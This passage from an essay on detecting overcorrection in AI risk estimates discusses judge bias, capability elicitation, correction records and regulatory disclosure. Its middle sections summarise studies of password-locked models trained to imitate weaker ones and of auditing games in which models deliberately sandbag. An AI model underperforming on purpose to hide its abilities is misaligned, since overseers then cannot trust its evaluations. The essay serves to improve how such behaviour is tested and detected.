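If no natural cases have known answers, the analyst can create some. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes an experiment that added known biases to answers and recorded how AI judges' verdicts changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo switched 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 384 and 291.

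A test for overcorrection needs to count changed verdicts in both directions. Suppose the analyst pads the worse answer in each pair. A judge that favours length will switch to the padded answer more often than away from it, while an overcorrected judge that penalises length will switch away more often, so its accuracy will seem to improve. An analyst who counts only the verdicts that went from right to wrong will miss the overcorrection.

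For capability tests, researchers can hide an ability of known size in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed what the model could do. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password.

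| Elicitation method | Result |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration, tasks with long answers | Often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred good demonstrations, multiple-choice questions | Recovered most of it |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | Often fell well short, however many there were |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations, coding | Recovered most of it |
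| The same, maths with a very weak starting point | Did much worse, because the model rarely found correct solutions to learn from |

No single uplift factor would suit all of these cases. The correction still needed may be small after one good demonstration on a coding task but large after poor ones. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that their result for weaker demonstrations makes some real evaluations less conclusive, including Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

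A developer could use a password-locked model to check its whole pipeline. Suppose the model completes 40 tasks without the password and 50 with it, and the testers and policy staff process it as usual without knowing this. If they repeat the double correction from the opening example, the board will treat the model's score as 60, and whoever planted the model will know that this is 10 points too high. The developer should also submit a model with nothing hidden, because a pipeline that adds 10 points to every score will overrate that model too.

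*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included honest models as controls. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and another team had to identify them. The second team classified only one of the five correctly using prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activity. It missed one underperforming model and accused all three honest ones. When it could also train the models, it got two right. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved honest ones as well. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was deliberately underperforming, and a tester who adds a further allowance for this may be correcting for a problem that never existed.

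Planted cases may be easier to detect than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model whose underperformance was not planted might be even harder to unlock.

### Test 5: compare past estimates with what people found later

The last test compares the pipeline's past estimates with what the true values turned out to be and checks whether the errors tend to be in the same direction. This takes more cases than most developers have. If individual errors typically vary by 15 points, it takes about nine models to distinguish an average error of 10 points from chance, and about 36 for an average error of 5. The pipeline must also have stayed the same, or the errors will reflect corrections that are no longer in use.

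Corrections to forecasts are the easiest to check, because the questions resolve and the forecasts can be compared with the outcomes. The √3 factor was retested this way on newer questions. Corrections to reward models can also be checked if the weights are downloadable, which is how Lamparth and colleagues could retest published corrections. Taylor and colleagues released their models and a selection of transcripts and results, so others can try new methods on them and compare the answers.

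Company reports on dangerous capabilities are much less useful for detecting an overcorrection. The 2025 reports described elicitation so poorly that an outsider who later got a higher score couldn't tell which part of the original test had fallen short.

Later discoveries about a model's capabilities also reveal undercorrection more clearly than overcorrection. If users get more out of a model than the developer estimated, the developer corrected too little, but if they get less, the developer may have corrected too much or the users may not have tried hard enough. When a developer blocks a model because of an inflated score, the public can't use the model to show that the score was wrong. A record built from released models will therefore contain too few overcorrections.

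### Why fitting to the remaining error works

*Doubly robust estimation* is a well-developed statistical method for combining two corrections without adjusting for the same bias twice. It starts with one model's predictions, then uses a second model to correct only the errors left in those predictions.

Suppose a developer wants to know how many of 100 tasks a model could complete with the best elicitation, but can test only 50 that thoroughly. Half of the 100 tasks are easy, with a true success rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a rate of 20%, so the true overall rate is 50%. The testers choose 40 hard tasks and 10 easy ones. The model succeeds on 16 of the 50, or 32%, which is 18 percentage points too low because hard tasks are overrepresented.

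The developer can correct this in two ways. It can predict the success rate for each kind of task and average the predictions over all 100, or it can give more weight to results from the kinds of task that testers were unlikely to choose. Either method adds 18 points to the raw score, which gives 50%. Adding both corrections gives 68%.

The doubly robust estimate, in the form that *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* sets out for medical treatments, is

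average of *m* + average of *T*(*y* − *m*)/*p*

For each task, *m* is the predicted success rate, *y* is the actual result, *p* is the chance that testers would choose the task, and *T* is 1 if they tested it and 0 if they didn't. The second part contains only the prediction errors, *y* − *m*. If the predictions are right, these errors average to zero, so the second part adds nothing.

| Predictions | Chances of selection | Estimate |
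|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50% |
| Wrong (60% for every task) | Right | 50% |
| Right | Wrong (50% for every task) | 50% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 32% |

The estimate is correct if either model is right. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Marginal Cumulative Incidence Curves for Competing Risk Analysis* explains that when one model fits well, the formula reduces to the estimate that model would have given alone.

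The method requires researchers to have measured everything relevant, as Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) state in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*. If the testers had also avoided tasks on which the model looked strong, and nobody had recorded this, both statistical models could be wrong at once.

### When a correction removes a real effect

Fitting a correction to the remaining error prevents a double count, but it doesn't show whether the correction should have been made. Epidemiologists call making an adjustment that should not be made *over-adjustment*. A common form is controlling for a step through which a cause produces its effect.

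*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulates a study of education and breast cancer. In the simulation, more education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall, but it also made women less likely to smoke, and smoking raised the risk. Controlling for smoking removed this protective route, and the estimated effect of education rose to 13 points. The paper shows that such a mistake can exaggerate or reverse an effect if the blocked route has the opposite effect to the others, although researchers often assume that it only makes the effect look smaller.

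A similar mistake occurs when a length correction also removes credit for explaining more, which Bu and colleagues objected to in earlier methods. Refitting won't expose this, because once a team has removed the whole length effect, a second length correction will shrink to zero, just as it would after a perfect first correction. Someone has to use evidence from outside the reward model to decide how much of the length effect is legitimate.

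Reviewers tend to look for missing corrections rather than excessive ones. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* covers 84 reviews. Their quality assessments covered confounding, the bias that adjustment is meant to remove, in 54% of the reviews, but over-adjustment in only 2%.

### What the tests can't detect

No one can directly observe a model's highest capability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a prompt that brings it out. The value treated as true in a capability test is therefore only the best result so far. Staff who followed Anthropic's old instruction to check whether an alarm was overly conservative would have faced this problem.

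Disasters are too rare to calibrate forecasts on. To rule out a 1% chance of disaster per release with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 releases without one. Analysts can calibrate on minor incidents instead, but they must assume that forecasters make the same errors about both.

Comparing a pipeline's scores with a reference can't reveal an overcorrection if the reference contains the same correction. If a model's true score is 50, and the pipeline and an auditor's test each add 10 unnecessary points, both will report 60. Length-controlled evaluation can hide an excessive length correction in this way, because it also adjusts for length.

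Lamparth and colleagues proved a stronger result for reward models. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting models for training. The correction worked in the first case. In the second, it helped overall but made another bias worse. In the third, that other bias got worse and quality fell, and in the fourth, the correction went too far. An auditor could not distinguish these cases using any score calculated from the fixed test answers, even if they knew the true quality of every answer, because the trained models would write different answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking what models produce after training or selection with the corrected rewards, using at least two different starting models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

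### Which test suits which case

| Test | Reward models | Capability tests | Compute thresholds | Combined forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the error | Yes, if correctness is checkable | Only against a much stronger test | Roughly, using later test scores | Yes, after questions resolve |
| Switching off | Yes, but may require retraining | Yes, with a strong reference test | Shows only the size of each adjustment | Yes, at almost no cost |
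| Refitting | Yes | With enough well-tested models | Yes, for estimates of progress | Yes |
| Planted cases | Yes | Yes, with locked models | For calculations only | Yes, with simulated forecasters |
| Past estimates | Yes, with open weights | Mainly reveals corrections that were too small | Slowly | Yes |

Overcorrection is hardest to detect in compute thresholds, because no amount of computation corresponds to a known level of danger. If a threshold is meant to track a fixed level of ability, regulators could test models just above it each year. A steady decline in the models' scores would suggest that the yearly adjustments were too large.

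Regulators can check the calculations sooner by using a hypothetical model. They could give staff the chip records from the earlier synthetic-data example, where the correct total is 9 × 10^24 operations, and see whether anyone counts the synthetic examples twice.

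## How to record which corrections have been made

Most tests for overcorrection need known answers, extra runs or retraining. Teams can prevent many double counts with less work by writing down each adjustment when they make it. A *correction record* lists the corrections and safety margins already applied to a number, with the size and basis of each. Teams should include the record whenever they pass on the number, so that the next team knows what is left to correct.

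### What the record contains

Whoever makes an adjustment records the bias, its direction and estimated size, and the layer where they made the adjustment. They mark the entry as a correction or a margin and note whether they calculated the adjustment from raw or already corrected data. They give the evidence, name an owner who can answer questions, and state the condition for removing the entry.

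Here is a record for a variant of the opening example. The model completed 40 of 100 break-in tasks, and the original limit was 55.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias or uncertainty | Weak prompts and missing tools | Past assessments proved inaccurate | Exact size of the shortfall |
| Direction and size | Scores 10 points too low | Scores 10 points too low | 3 points either way |
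| Adjustment | Add 10 to the score | Lower the limit by 10 | Lower the limit by 3 |
| Layer | Testing | Release policy | Release policy |
| Type | Correction | Correction | Margin |
| Worked out from | Raw scores | **Raw scores** | Corrected scores |
| Evidence | Retests of 12 older models | The same 12 retests | Spread of the 12 retests |
| Owner | Head of testing | Head of policy | Head of policy |
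| Remove when | Testers adopt the better prompts and tools | No condition given | New retests narrow the range |

The words in bold show the duplicate. The policy staff worked from raw scores, which still contained the shortfall that the testers had corrected. Both teams relied on the same retests but described the bias differently, so a reader who compared only the names might have missed the overlap. With all three entries, the board compares a score of 50 with a limit of 42 and blocks the model. Without entry 2, the limit is 52, so the board can release the model and keep its 3-point margin.

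Two corrections based on the same retests are worth investigating, but they aren't necessarily double-counted, because the teams may have been correcting for different causes. Refitting the second correction to scores that already include the first would show how much of the second is still needed.

Entry 3 also depends on entry 1. Once the testers adopt the better prompts and tools, the model scores 50 directly and entry 1 is no longer needed. The 3-point margin covered doubt about the size of that correction, so the head of policy has to reconsider the margin at the same time. Noting such links saves someone from rediscovering them.

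An empty record is also useful. In the earlier case where each team left the correction to the other, the board would have seen from it that nobody had adjusted the score or the limit.

### Why the uncorrected figure should stay with the corrected one

A reader can sometimes recover the raw figure by reversing the adjustments, but many can't be reversed. If testers add 10 points to a score that can't exceed 100, raw scores of 93 and 97 both become 100. If they count some failed runs as successes, a final score of 50 could come from a raw score of 40 or 45. Keeping the raw figure lets a later team replace an outdated correction instead of adding another on top of it. The raw figure needs a clear label, or someone may mistake it for the best estimate.

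Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should report what a model can do both before and after they add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. At the time, OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only the results before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only the results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

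Unlike a correction, which changes only the estimate, a safeguard changes what the model does, but a single figure is ambiguous in the same way. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the harmless questions correctly. Someone who saw only the compliance rates could not tell that o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro if its safeguards failed.

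Reporting only one figure can also lead to a double count. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of dangerous questions and complies 15% of the time, whether or not it can answer correctly. It then gives a correct answer to 10.5% of the questions. An analyst who mistakes the 10.5% for the model's capability and multiplies it by 15% to account for refusals gets about 1.6%, which makes the model look safer than it is.

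A correction made during training may leave no uncorrected figure to record. A team that curates its preference data to remove length bias can keep the original data or an earlier version of the reward model. If it has kept neither, it should at least record that it made the correction.

### What AI developers disclose

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, normally before releasing a model. Under Measure 7.2, they justify their view that the risks are acceptable and describe their safety margins in detail. Under Measure 7.3, they describe how they elicited the model's abilities and how its scores vary between test settings. They also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, much as Bowen and colleagues recommend. When they update the report, they add a changelog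 with the reasons for the changes, a version number and a date.

Neither measure requires developers to state whether the margin repeats a correction already made in elicitation. The table compares the two main sets of disclosure rules with the fields of a correction record. Its last column refers to the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes under its 2026 policy.

| Field | EU Code | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
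|---|---|---|
| Bias and size | Partly, through the account of elicitation | No separate item |
| Correction or margin | Details of margins | No separate item |
| Raw or corrected data | No | No |
| Evidence | All relevant test results | Test results and other evidence |
| Owner | For each risk, not each adjustment | The chief executive and one officer approve the whole report |
| Condition for removal | Only for the finding that the risk is acceptable | No separate item |
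| Uncorrected figure | Partly, through scores in different settings | No separate item |

Under the Code, developers must describe what would undermine their finding that a risk is acceptable, and update the report if it happens. They don't have to describe what would make a margin unnecessary.

The AI Office could still reconstruct much of a correction record. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their tests for at least ten years after release, and keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. They don't have to compile this information until the Office asks for it, so two overlapping entries might never appear together. A developer could voluntarily fix this by adding one sentence to its account of the margins, such as "These margins were calculated from scores obtained after fine-tuning."

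Many companies have disclosed too little for anyone to compile even a partial record of their corrections. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared eight companies' reports with the Code's elicitation standard. It found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several methods, including extra attempts and better tools.

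The details matter because a score may already include a large correction. For GPT-5, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, while Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. An analyst therefore needs to know how many attempts a score reflects before adding an allowance for persistent attackers. OpenAI also reported using special fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", in the Institute's words, but did not specify which tests had received which, so a reader could not tell whether any particular score needed a further correction.

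Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. Corrections and margins could go under "additional relevant factors", one of the policy's required items, but nothing requires Anthropic to list them.

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models could automate research and so cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had rated that risk very low, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the model had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. The judgement concerned what the model could do within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold or tools.

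An answer to that question already allows for better elicitation. An analyst who recorded it only as "staff think the model cannot do the job" and then added an uplift factor for better scaffolds would count some of the same improvements twice. METR criticized the evidence as weak, which a correction record would not have fixed. It did not report that anyone had double-counted.

Corrections are harder to track when ratings are given in words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a later report, notes that the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction. A company can change a rating like this because a model has become more capable or because staff want a larger safety margin, so the record should give the reason.

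Developers can also inherit caution from each other. METR's sample framework suggests a danger level for chemical and biological weapons based on three models whose developers had taken a "precautionary approach" and treated them as possibly dangerous. A new model that performs about as well on similar tests would be presumed to have reached that level, so the level already includes the earlier developers' margin. A company that adopts it and adds its own margin, for the same doubt about whether such models are dangerous, corrects for one uncertainty twice. METR's wording permits this, though METR offers the framework only as an example. The company could avoid it by recording that the danger level already contains a margin.

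### Rules in chemicals, banking and public projects

EPA's 1999 draft on the children's safety factor relied on a legal interpretation that merged this factor with the older one for missing studies. EPA also assigned each kind of gap to one stage of the assessment. Staff assessing toxicity dealt with missing toxicity studies, staff assessing exposure dealt with missing exposure data, and the final stage covered only concerns that the first two had left. Assessors were to document their decisions and reasons at every stage.

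Responsibility for a missing study could move from one stage to another. EPA planned to expand its core set of critical studies from five to six, and later to eight. Staff would consider the absence of a newly required study at the final stage until that study joined the core set, when the toxicity staff would take over. If the record was an undated note reading "missing study", the final-stage allowance could therefore remain after the toxicity staff had added their own. Recording a condition for removal, such as "until this study joins the core set", would prevent that.

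EPA kept the principle in its 2002 guidance, under which staff ask whether the factors already in an assessment protect children adequately. This suggests the approach was workable, but it doesn't show that double-counting became less common. In the 1999 draft, EPA said only that it believed documentation would help.

European banking rules separate corrections from margins more explicitly. Some banks use their own models to estimate how many borrowers will default and how much the bank will lose, which determines how much capital they must hold. The law requires these banks to first adjust for biases as far as possible (European Banking Authority [EBA], 2026). They then add a *margin of conservatism* related to the expected range of estimation errors.

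The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) set more detailed rules, which supervisors and banks must make every effort to follow. Under the section on *Treatment of deficiencies and margin of conservatism*, banks list every deficiency that biases an estimate or adds uncertainty beyond the general estimation error. Category A covers faults in data and methods, category B covers changes in lending policy and other sources of uncertainty, and category C covers general estimation error. The list must include problems found by the bank's risk, validation and audit teams, so it combines what separate groups know.

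Suppose a bank's files show that 2% of borrowers default each year, but some files are missing and the bank's best estimate is 2.5%. The extra 0.5 points is a correction. If the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 2.7% given the missing files, the bank might add a category A margin of 0.2 points. Adding 0.1 points for a recent change in lending policy and 0.3 points for general estimation error brings the final figure to 3.1%. If an analyst mistakenly measured the category A margin from the raw 2% to the worst case of 2.7%, the margin would be 0.7 points and the final figure would be 3.6%, because the 0.5-point correction would be counted twice.

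The system still takes work and still leaves some risk of double-counting. After almost ten years of experience, EBA is considering an optional simpler method for categories A and B when working out the parts separately is complex or "risks double counting". It is also considering a standard margin for category C. EBA gives no figures for how often banks count something twice, but its proposal is good evidence that labelling adjustments isn't enough when their causes are hard to separate.

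The UK Treasury's guidance for public projects resembles the residual correction described earlier. Planners start with a general addition for optimism bias and reduce it as they identify and cost specific risks. Suppose they add 40% to a £100 million estimate, then identify £15 million of specific risks that the addition was meant to cover. If they include the £15 million in the estimate, they should reduce the general addition from £40 million to £25 million, which keeps the total at £140 million. If they instead apply 40% to the new £115 million estimate, the total rises to £161 million.

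This method needs a record of earlier corrections, which the railway study lacked. Its researchers had to assume how much Network Rail's planners had already added. A line in each budget stating the allowance would have let them check.

### Objections to keeping a record

A complete record could take a lot of work. The EBA describes the burden of modelling and supervisory review as high in the areas it wants to simplify, and AI developers already write long reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report is 186 pages long, although he thought its disclosures were valuable.

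Much of the work in banking seems to come from calculating a separate margin for each deficiency. Listing the deficiencies takes less effort, and the sample record for an AI test needs only three entries. Developers can reduce the work by recording only adjustments large enough to affect a decision, but they would still need to watch for small ones that add up, for instance by recording their combined size.

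A table of exact figures can also make guesses look like measurements. Even in chemical regulation, where researchers have written about uncertainty for decades, the National Academies' *Science and Decisions* found no guidelines on how much detail an uncertainty analysis needs. EPA refused to use a formula to divide its default factor of 10 among the factor's purposes, because it wanted to judge each pesticide on its data.

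The record can be useful without being precise. In the sample, the duplicate correction is visible in the rows for data and evidence, and would be even if both sizes were listed as "unknown, but scores run low". Staff can enter a range or only a direction, and leave the size blank when they have no basis for an estimate. Later teams can also see from a blank that they shouldn't try to reverse the adjustment by arithmetic.

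Companies may fear that a record of corrections will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. A detailed description of a developer's best elicitation methods could show others how to bring out dangerous abilities. But a reader checking for overlap needs to know, for example, that testers fine-tuned the model and that its score rose by 10 points, and seldom needs the prompts or training data. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the full report in confidence, and the public version can omit sensitive commercial information.

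Outsiders can also check what a company withholds. For Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025), METR and an internal review team saw all the text removed from the public version and commented on whether removing it was appropriate. Under its current policy, Anthropic discloses where it has redacted text and aims to explain why briefly. It must obtain a full outside review when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review of any report, though that review may stay private. Without such checks, the public may have to trust the company's account of its corrections.

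The most serious objection is that managers could use the record as an excuse to strip out margins. A list of every precaution shows someone under commercial pressure what they could cut. Staff who expect this might hide a margin inside their best estimate, which would make the record misleading.

It would help to make margins harder to remove than to add. EPA may depart from the default tenfold factor for children only if reliable data show that the alternative is safe, and a developer could apply the same standard to any entry marked as a margin. The developer could also require someone other than the person who wants the release to approve the removal. People could still dispute such rules, but the dispute would be open. In *Dichlorvos (DDVP); Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand*, the agency rejected an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that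 EPA had unlawfully reduced the factor for one pesticide. The group could make its case because the factor had a name, a default size and a legal test for changing it.

Leaving margins unrecorded doesn't protect them either. In the example above, where an alarm went off too early, a record would have shown the manager that they should remove the uplift factor, not the 6x buffer.
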